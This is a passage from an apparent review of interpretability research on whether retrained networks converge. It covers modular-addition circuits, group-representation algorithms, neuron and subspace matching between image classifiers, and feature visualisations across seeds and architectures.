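The second step needs multiplication, which a transformer's attention mechanism can provide. To see what happens without it, Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with standard attention and another in which every attention weight had the same fixed value. The fixed-attention network can only add the two embeddings before they reach its ReLU layer. Halving their sum gives the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

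cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to find out which line it is. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values. Two ReLUs are enough for that, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). And because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a suitable combination of absolute values gives each answer c a score of roughly

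|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions closest to each line look like slices. The correct answer still gets the highest score, but its margin shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10.

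The two networks behaved differently on several tests. One measure is near 0 if the score of the correct answer depends only on a − b, and near 1 if a − b makes no difference. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention. The Pizza treats its two inputs symmetrically, so the output's gradients with respect to the two embeddings should be the same, but in the Clock they generally differ. The gradients' cosine similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with standard attention. When the experimenters kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

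Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As attention became stronger, one-layer networks changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks changing at higher attention strengths. Chance also seems to matter, since after several tries they obtained a Pizza network with full attention and a width of 1,024.

Zhong and colleagues' comparisons leave out most of the networks they trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met their criterion for a circular embedding. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not work out the algorithms those networks use. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The criterion may explain part of the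 discrepancy, because it requires the four main directions of the embedding to be almost perfect cosine waves.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the only number in both sets is 10.

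A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but the neurons do something similar. The input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where n is the modulus, f is the neuron's frequency, and s and t are fixed shifts. McCracken and colleagues prove that such a neuron is active only on a set of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for frequency f. They call this set an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the correct answer is what these sets have in common.

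To test this, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks without attention) with one to four layers, varying the seed and the modulus n. When they replaced the neurons with fitted sine curves, accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of the settings. Their theory also implies that a network needs only about log n frequencies to score the correct answer well above the others, and the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in all three kinds of network (Clock-type, Pizza-type and MLP). The exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about n/2 frequencies for reasons they don't know. In transformers, fitting the neurons after the first layer also required terms that depend on a + b.

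This contradicts Zhong and colleagues less than it may seem to, because McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and Pizza circuits may be very different in detail. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that one can program with different data structures.

A later paper by an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), does contradict it. The team downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type, and examined all first-layer neurons with the same frequency together. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons would trace a circle. Instead, they filled a disc in both networks, which is what adding the two embeddings produces. In each case, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance.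 The team also proved that the result has to be a disc if neurons have the form above with equal shifts for both inputs. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, the neurons needed four dimensions and formed a torus.

The disc is good evidence that the "Clock" network doesn't multiply its inputs before the ReLU layer. That multiplication was the main difference between the two proposed algorithms. The two kinds of network still produce different outputs, so they are not functionally equivalent.

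### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements that meets certain conditions. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups with four seeds each, and an MLP on S5 with 50 seeds.

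"A Toy Model of Universality" proposes an algorithm that works for any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab. Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use one or several of them. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, has six, apart from a trivial one that assigns 1 to every element.

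According to Chughtai and colleagues, all the networks used this algorithm, but with different representations. On S5, the most common combination was the sign representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some seeds led to three or more representations, and none of the 50 led to the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that "weak universality" holds, in which networks draw on a common family of circuits. They reject "strong universality", which would require the same features and circuits in every network.

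Their results for modular addition are weaker evidence against strong universality than they look. Four transformers trained on addition modulo 113 learned the frequencies 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. Only 56 appears in more than one network. But multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns each correct sum modulo 113 into another correct sum, and this relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. An untrained network treats all labels alike, so all 56 frequencies are equally likely, just as a curve detector is equally likely to be at any index in its layer. No such relabelling turns one of the six representations of S5 into another, so the variation on S5 is a real difference between the networks.

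Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for S5 and for S6, the reorderings of six objects, and came to a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that the input to nearly every neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In their example, each of the two reorderings being combined contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input. The two contributions cancel exactly when the combined reordering sends object 1 to position 5, so if the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that does this. Twenty-five such pairs of object and position are enough to identify any element of S5 without multiplying matrices.

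Both groups supported their accounts with interventions on the network, and part of the reason they could still disagree is mathematical. Any quantity that depends only on where a reordering sends object 1 lies, apart from a constant, entirely within the space that belongs to the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard representations accounted for practically all the variance of the embeddings in their main S5 network, but a network built from cosets like those in the example could produce the same result. Removing the component for ρ(ab) from the standard neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, although it made up only 11% of these neurons' variance (compared with 77% for ρ(a) and ρ(b)). That shows the component is essential, but information about the combined reordering would be essential in a coset circuit too.

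The dispute is about how the networks combine their inputs. It does not affect the finding that representations vary between seeds, because one can measure which representations are present without knowing how the network uses them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) has since described another candidate algorithm, the "ρ-set circuit". McCracken and colleagues regard the cosets in S5 as a special case of their approximate cosets and conjecture that the same holds for all groups, though their experiments cover only modular addition.

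### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single fixed network has only one valid explanation. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it.

They first tested candidate circuits by removing everything else from the network and checking whether the remainder still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

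Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. One can compute XOR, for instance, as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". To test a candidate set of neurons, they copied its activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 possible locations in the network.

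Networks trained with other random seeds and sizes gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues see two ways to respond. One is to accept several explanations as long as each helps predict or control the network. Defenders of a method for locating algorithms in networks took this position when critics objected that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways. The other way is to adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

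These counts may overstate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added to some of them, so a circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in sixteen. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that don't affect the answer, in which case they hardly conflict. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the earlier layers, which contain most of the network's neurons.

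These results make it harder to compare retrained networks. If two researchers report different circuits for two retrained copies of a network, the copies may still work the same way, because each researcher may have found one of many circuits that pass the test. Before concluding that the copies differ, researchers would have to test each circuit in the other copy.

### Level of description and scale

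Whether a description holds across retrained networks also depends on how detailed it is. "Each group of neurons narrows down the answer using one frequency" fits nearly all the modular-addition networks that McCracken and colleagues studied, but it doesn't predict which frequencies to delete to disable a new copy. A list of frequencies identifies which to delete, but only for the copy it came from. Chughtai and colleagues suggest an intermediate level of detail, a periodic table of features like the one Olah and colleagues envisaged, compiled from many networks. Their main S5 network used only two of the six representations, so studying it alone could not have revealed the others. They recommend that anyone who finds a circuit in one model look for it in retrained copies.

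It is unclear whether large models would give similar results. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of valid explanations rose with the size of the network but fell when they trained it on more logic gates at once, up to four. A large language model is far bigger and trained on far more tasks, so its size would tend to increase the number of explanations and its range of tasks would tend to reduce it. Nobody can enumerate its circuits to find out which effect is stronger.

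## Matching neurons between retrained image classifiers

Nobody can work out a photograph classifier's whole algorithm from its weights, so researchers compare retrained copies by how their neurons respond to the same images. Most of this work builds on a 2015 study by Li and colleagues. Later studies using other measures reached quite different conclusions about how much two copies have in common.

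### Four copies of AlexNet

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks closely followed the design of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. AlexNet split some layers in half to fit on two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed this split so that any groups of neurons they found would come from training. The four networks correctly classified 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images.

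For two of the copies, correlations between first-layer neurons in one and their closest counterparts in the other ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. The image patches that most strongly activated each neuron looked nearly the same within the best-matched pairs but showed different things within the worst. Average agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth, where 92% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

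Li and colleagues got qualitatively the same result with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships. The pairs they show for this check come from the first two layers, so the check is weaker evidence about the fourth layer, where a hidden non-linear relationship would matter most.

A correlation of 0.3 may not indicate any shared feature. Two neurons that detect different patterns will still correlate somewhat if both respond more to high-contrast parts of a photograph. Li and colleagues did not report a comparison with untrained networks, which would show how much of the correlation arises this way.

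### Predicting one neuron from several

A neuron without a close counterpart may still correspond to a combination of neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each neuron of one network as a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of another. They penalised the size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero. If a heavily penalised map predicts as well as an unpenalised one, a few neurons in one network are enough to predict each neuron in the other.

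| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.477 |

The heaviest penalty leaves the map with almost no weights, so an error of about 0.5 is roughly what predicting nothing would give. In the first layer, a moderate penalty gave an error of 0.235 with an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction. In the second layer, the error was 0.392 with an average of 2.5 neurons, nearly as low as the unpenalised map's error.

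Li and colleagues conclude that small groups of neurons in the two networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but that the individual neurons that form the basis of each subspace differ. In the second layer, for instance, they found four neurons in one network and three in the other that respond to green objects. They describe the code in the first two layers as a mix of "local" features, which a single neuron represents, and "slightly distributed" features, which a few neurons represent together.

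The evidence for this is good in the first layer, where the unpenalised map removes about two thirds of the error. In the second layer it removes only about a quarter, leaving most of these neurons' activity unpredicted. In the fifth layer, the unpenalised map did slightly worse than the most heavily penalised one. On the data used for fitting, it should do at least as well, because it can use the same weights as any penalised map. Training probably failed to find the best unpenalised map, a possibility Li and colleagues also raise, and they draw no strong conclusion about layers three to five.

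### Matching groups of neurons

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) replaced these fitted maps with an exact definition of matching. It represents each neuron by the vector of its activations over the test inputs. A group of neurons X in one network and a group Y in another match exactly if their vectors span the same subspace. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can get the same information from either group. The groups match approximately, with tolerance ε, if the distance from each vector in X to the span of Y is at most ε times that vector's length, and vice versa.

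The union of two matches is also a match, so any two layers have a single largest one. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all the neurons in both layers and delete any that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance. They repeat this until no more neurons can be deleted. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain. They also look for "simple" matches, which cannot be split into smaller ones. Many simple matches with one neuron from each layer would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron.

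Wang and colleagues trained five copies of each VGG and ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 91% to 95% accurate. The matching score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, but even there they found very few small simple matches. They think layers near the output agree because two accurate networks must give similar answers.

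This result looks much more pessimistic than Li and colleagues' near-perfect pairs in the first layer, partly because of the threshold. If we ignore the means, which Wang and colleagues do not subtract, the activation vectors of two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 differ by 87% of their length. A tolerance of 0.3 would require a correlation of about 0.95.

The deletion procedure can also hide partial agreement. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons x₁ and x₂ of equal length, and the other has y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and an unrelated neuron y₂. The first layer predicts y₁ perfectly. But x₁ and x₂ are each 0.71 of their length away from the span of y₁ and y₂, so the procedure deletes both at any tolerance below 0.71. It then deletes y₁ too, because no neurons are left to reproduce it, and the score is zero.

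Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objects that two networks can have identical outputs but no match in the hidden layer. His example contains an error, because for the input (1, 1) one network outputs (0, 0) and the other outputs (1, 1). The functionally equivalent networks f and g in the discussion of implementation invariance support a weaker form of his point. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁) in f and ReLU(x₁ − 1) in g, and neither is a weighted sum of the other network's hidden neurons, so only half of the hidden neurons match exactly.

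Johnson also argues that two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic and should therefore count as the same representation. By that standard, any two layers of equal rank would be identical, whatever they respond to, and the comparison would be nearly useless. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their networks learned different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure.

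### Distances between images

Mehrer and colleagues compared distances between images, as described earlier, instead of matching neurons. Their ten copies agreed closely in the first layer. Agreement fell with depth, to a squared correlation of 44% in the last layer of their main nine-layer design and 71% in the last layer of a second, seven-layer design.

To judge how large this drop is, they also trained networks on separate sets of photographs from the same categories. Agreement fell by a similar amount, so changing only the seed can reduce agreement about as much as changing all the training images.

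The copies differed mainly in how they represented images within a category. Training rewards a classifier for separating cats from trucks but does little to determine which cats end up close together. Consistent with this, layers that separated the categories more strongly differed more across copies.

Mehrer and colleagues followed the same networks through training and found that agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose (the correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.91). *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes a finding that networks that generalise are more similar across random starting weights than networks that overfit. These findings could both be true, because copies could become less alike as they train and still end up more alike than copies that had overfitted.

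Dropout reduced the differences but did not remove them. Training with a dropout rate of 60% raised agreement in the last layer from 44% to 65%. Averaging the distances over ten runs with dropout still active at test time raised it further, to 68%. At a dropout rate of 80%, agreement fell again because even the arrangement of the category averages became less consistent.

Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of AlexNet on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 58.1%. Agreement between the copies was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and was 84% in the layer before the output. These networks resemble Li and colleagues' in design, training data and accuracy. Yet by Mehrer and colleagues' measure the copies share most of the variation in every layer, while by Li and colleagues' measure 92% of the neurons in the fourth layer lack a good match.

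### Why the two levels disagree

Both results can be true because rotating a layer's activations lowers the correlations between single neurons but doesn't change the Euclidean distances between images. In a layer of 384 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, each new neuron's highest correlation with any original neuron would be only about 0.15 after a random rotation.

The choice of test images adds to the gap. Mehrer and colleagues used 100 images from each of ten categories, so networks with similar distances between categories, such as cats and trucks, already share much of the variation in the distances. For convolutional layers, Li and colleagues compared responses at every position in the images, so two neurons could differ at many more points.

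But rotation alone does not fit Li and colleagues' results. About 30 of the 384 neurons in the fourth layer still had a match above 0.5, compared with 0.15 in the idealised calculation. Real neurons are correlated, which raises the chance level, so a proper test has to rotate real activations.

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) matched neurons between retrained image classifiers to compare two hypotheses. The "arbitrary basis hypothesis" is that retrained networks share a subspace but have arbitrary axes within it. The alternative, the "convergent basis hypothesis", is that individual neurons also come to respond alike. When two layers have the same width, their score equals the average correlation under one-to-one matching. When the widths differ, a neuron can divide its match among several partners.

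They trained two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then gradually rotated the activations of one copy towards a random set of axes. CKA ignores rotation, so it would not change. The matching score was highest with the original neurons and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, another architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories.

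Khosla and Williams suggest that the cause is the nonlinearity, which ties a hidden layer to its own axes. They say the axes of different networks are similar but not identical, and note that most hidden neurons have no obvious meaning to humans.

The rotation test is good evidence against completely arbitrary axes, but it doesn't show by itself that neurons share specific features. Suppose two networks each have 64 neurons, and every neuron's activation is the image's contrast plus independent noise with the same variance as the contrast. Any neuron in one network then correlates at 0.5 with any neuron in the other. After a random rotation, some of the new units rise with contrast and others fall, so the average correlation drops to about zero, even though the original neurons had only contrast in common. Rotating untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the observed drop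 comes from such general effects.

A later conference abstract from the same group, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), broadens the claim. It reports consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. It also reports practical advantages of these axes, such as fewer active neurons.

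In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to show that the axes themselves improve performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, adding a term to the training objective that pushed one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

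This result may have a simpler explanation. A network that copies the neurons of a trained reference also receives information about useful features, and a network pushed away from those neurons has to avoid those features. The matching score depends on both the information in the whole layer and the layer's axes, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A cleaner test would push networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which holds the same information on different axes.

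*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the choice of measure should matter less for difficult tasks, because a hard enough task constrains its minimal solutions so much that good performance alone forces networks to agree even on individual units. The fourth layer of Li and colleagues' networks is far from such agreement, but this doesn't refute the theory, because trained networks need not be minimal solutions.

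These experiments all compare few designs. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) criticise the field for typically using a handful of models, one dataset and one measure, and for examining networks only after training. They set out to compare alignment across layers, during training and on images unlike the training data, and applied three families of measures to dozens of vision models and thousands of pairs of layers. Such a study can apply different measures to the same networks, which is not possible when comparing Li and colleagues' AlexNets with Mehrer and colleagues' networks.

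### Neurons that respond alike but do different work

Even a perfect correlation only shows that two neurons respond alike to the test images. Their outgoing weights, which determine how they affect the rest of the network, can still differ. Suppose a wheel detector in one network has a large positive weight towards "car". In a retrained copy, an equally good wheel detector might lower the score for "boat" and have almost no effect on "car", because a second wheel detector raises the "car" score instead. Activation matching would pair the "boat" detector with the original at a correlation near 1, but deleting each one would affect its network's output differently.

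A related problem is that correlation ignores the size of a neuron's response. In the second layer of one of Li and colleagues' networks, the most active neuron responding to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8. Similar neurons in two of the other networks averaged about 27. Ignoring this difference is right if the next layer's weights compensate for it, as they can in a ReLU network. If they don't, horizontal lines have a much larger influence in the first network. One would have to examine the weights to find out.

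A poor match also doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant. Li and colleagues suggested removing the neurons without counterparts to see how much performance drops, but left that experiment to future work. If accuracy hardly changed, the neurons that retraining fails to reproduce might be mostly incidental. If it dropped a lot, that would mean each copy depends on features the others lack, and explaining only the shared neurons would miss part of how a copy classifies images.

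## Feature visualisations across seeds and architectures

Correlations between neurons depend on the images the experimenter shows the networks. A feature visualisation needs no test images, because an optimiser creates an input that strongly activates the neuron. People can then compare visualisations from two networks by eye, but the optimiser and the person choosing which pairs to compare both affect how similar the networks look.

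### How the image is made

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which starts with choosing an objective, the number to maximise. It can be the activation of a neuron at one position, the activation of a whole channel, or a class logit, which is the score a classifier gives a class before converting scores into probabilities. Maximising the probability itself gave worse images, perhaps because the easiest way to raise it is often to lower the other classes' scores.

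The optimiser starts from an image of random noise. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the objective. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

Without further constraints, this produces mostly noise and fine patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. Researchers suppress them with regularisers, which are extra constraints on the image. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which also discourages real edges. Others slightly shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third kind, the learned prior, confines the search to images that resemble real data, such as those a generative model can produce. It gives the most realistic results,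 but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the prior.

Randomness affects this procedure in two ways. The network's random seed affects what its neurons respond to. The starting noise and the random shifts and rotations affect which image the optimiser finds for a given neuron.

The starting noise matters most when a neuron responds to several kinds of input. For one InceptionV1 neuron, ordinary feature visualisation produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together, with an added term that favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. It was also activated by a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.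 If two retrained networks both had this neuron, its visualisation might show eyes in one network and only fur in the other.

This variation remains when the starting image is a photograph instead of noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found that the result sometimes showed the same type of object as the starting photograph, but with different details. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes repeated random starts as one way to find several kinds of input that excite a neuron. Repeated starts would also provide a baseline for comparing networks, because a difference between two retrained copies means little if two runs on one copy differ as much.

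### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

The best-known case that different networks learn similar features comes from the Circuits articles in the online journal Distill, which began with *Zoom In*. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors, in a slightly earlier layer, respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies 15 of them in a layer of 256 channels.

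Olah and colleagues show visualisations of both types from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report seeing such low-level features in networks trained on the scene dataset Places365, and "repeatedly" in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The ImageNet observation is their closest to a retraining test, but they don't say how many networks they trained or how many detectors each contained.

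*High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet they are in the second convolutional layer, where Li and colleagues' neuron matching also found fairly good agreement.

The article also examines how the networks build these detectors. In InceptionV1, each detector combines the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas, in a different spatial arrangement. Factorising the weights into two components recovered these groups in InceptionV1 and similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Finding two components in every network is not evidence of similarity, because the method was set to find two. But the method did not force the components to separate fine textures from smooth ones, since a network could instead have built the detectors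 from earlier neurons that already had an orientation. This similarity in how the detectors are built is closer to the evidence Olah and colleagues asked for than a resemblance between pictures is.

The researchers selected these examples by hand. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every "non-trivial" vision model they had "carefully examined", but they don't say how many models that was. Neither article counts the matching neurons in the other networks or lists InceptionV1 features that the researchers looked for there and didn't find. The examples show that some early features recur across architectures, but not how many do.

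Two researchers can visualise different functions even when their models have the same name. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that the developers of Lucent, a visualisation library, had introduced small differences in a normalisation layer when they moved InceptionV1 to another programming framework. These differences significantly changed the model's behaviour.

### Retrained networks

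In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) mainly studied how attribution maps vary between retrained networks, but also tested visualisations. They used 20 independently trained copies of ResNet18 and ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they optimised one image against a single network and another against all 20 at once, averaging the networks' gradients at every step. They call the second kind "ensemble dreams".

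Judged by eye on ten pairs of images, the ensemble dreams were not qualitatively different from the single-network images, but they were often cleaner and seemed to show more complete features of the class.

Averaging 20 gradients shrinks whatever varies independently between the networks by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) and leaves the shared part intact. The recognisable ensemble images therefore suggest that, to some extent, the same features raise a class score across the networks. These images may look more complete because each network responds to the whole fish but noise in its gradient obscures part of it, or because one network relies on the fins and another on the scales, and the ensemble image shows both. Woerl and colleagues suggest that single networks model a class less completely than a set of networks does, though they call this a non-rigorous analogy. Scoring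 each single-network image with the other 19 networks would help to decide between the two explanations.

Class outputs are also the easiest case to compare. The training labels require every copy to have an output for tench, so these outputs can be matched by label. Hidden neurons have no labels, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether their visualisations would agree.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how similar optimised images are across random seeds. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) comes close, but it compares concepts extracted from the networks, not optimised images. It fine-tunes DINO and MAE, two vision models pretrained without labels, on bird photographs using different seeds. The average concept similarity was 0.89 between two DINO copies and 0.80 between DINO and MAE. Individual concepts changed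 with the seed, but the overall relationship between the two models did not. These seeds affected only the fine-tuning. If the DINO copies started from the same pretrained weights, as seems likely, retraining the whole model could lower their similarity.

### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) replaced hand-picking with an automatic search across eight models. Five of them analyse images. Three of these are versions of ResNet50, one trained with labels, one without labels and one with captions, and the other two are vision transformers trained without labels. The remaining three models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random input.

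The search takes four steps:

1. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and the other models process them.
2. For every pair of channels, one from the GAN and one from another model, the researchers resize the activation maps to the same size and correlate them over all images and positions. They compare channels from all layers.
3. They keep a pair only if each channel is among the other's five most similar channels in the opposite model.
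4. A GAN channel that has partners in all the other models forms a set of "Rosetta Neurons" with them. The researchers then group sets whose GAN channels resemble each other into concepts.

This typically gave around 50 concepts per dataset. For images of tench, the concepts included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, contours, and shading. ResNet50 has more than 20,000 channels, so 50 concepts can involve only a small share of them. But each search used a limited range of images, sometimes a single class, and could not find concepts absent from those images. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many features the models share in total.

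It is also hard to say how many of these concepts could arise by chance. Suppose two models have equal numbers of channels and all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. About half the channels in each model would still have a mutual best match in the other, so about one GAN channel in 32 would have such a match in all five other models. Allowing matches within the top five would raise both figures. Real correlations are not independent, so a proper baseline would require shuffling the images, and Dravid and colleagues report no such test.

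Better evidence comes from using the matches on new images. Dravid and colleagues searched for the GAN input that best reproduced each of 5,000 photographs. When they also rewarded agreement between matched neurons, a standard measure of reconstruction quality rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. In another experiment, they used matched neurons to transfer the poses of dogs in photographs to generated cats. Arbitrary pairs of neurons would probably not have helped with either task.

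Dravid and colleagues also used the GAN as a learned prior for visualisation, searching from different random inputs for images that activate a given pair of neurons. For one pair, the resulting images showed that the neurons responded to the colour red, not to hats. Correlation still misled the researchers in other cases. In one image of a dog with no visible tongue, two matched neurons were active where the tongue would normally be, perhaps because they respond to what usually surrounds a tongue.

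Their method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does show examples of Rosetta Neurons shared by diffusion transformers and image–text models of four sizes. It illustrates these neurons with the images that activate them most strongly, so the examples do not use the regulariser. Neither paper's examples test the effect of retraining, because the models differ in more than their seeds.

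### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and moves information between them using attention, which relies on vectors called queries, keys and values. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that standard feature visualisation produced uninterpretable images for the coordinates of these vectors. The paper points out that the vectors have relatively few dimensions, which may explain this. Another possible reason is that single coordinates of queries and keys have no fixed meaning, because of the symmetries described earlier.

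With improved techniques, the researchers did obtain interpretable images from other parts of the network. For example, they visualised a feature related to morbidity in a transformer trained on images and captions. But changing the procedure for a new architecture makes its images harder to compare with those from older architectures. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* warns that the image prior may favour one network over another and that different architectures often need different optimisation settings. A difference between a transformer's images and a convolutional network's could therefore come from the settings.

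*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids this problem by using real photographs. Human judges examined features from every layer of three vision transformers by looking at the photographs and patches that activated each feature most. Early layers mostly represented properties such as colours and lines, and later layers represented objects and other high-level concepts. One feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. The paper concludes that transformers, like convolutional networks, learn edges, curves and low-frequency textures.

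This agreement is about categories of features, so two networks can both have curve features but differ in how many they have, which orientations they cover and how later layers use them. Photographs show what usually accompanies a feature as well as what causes the response.

### Whether networks treat the images like photographs

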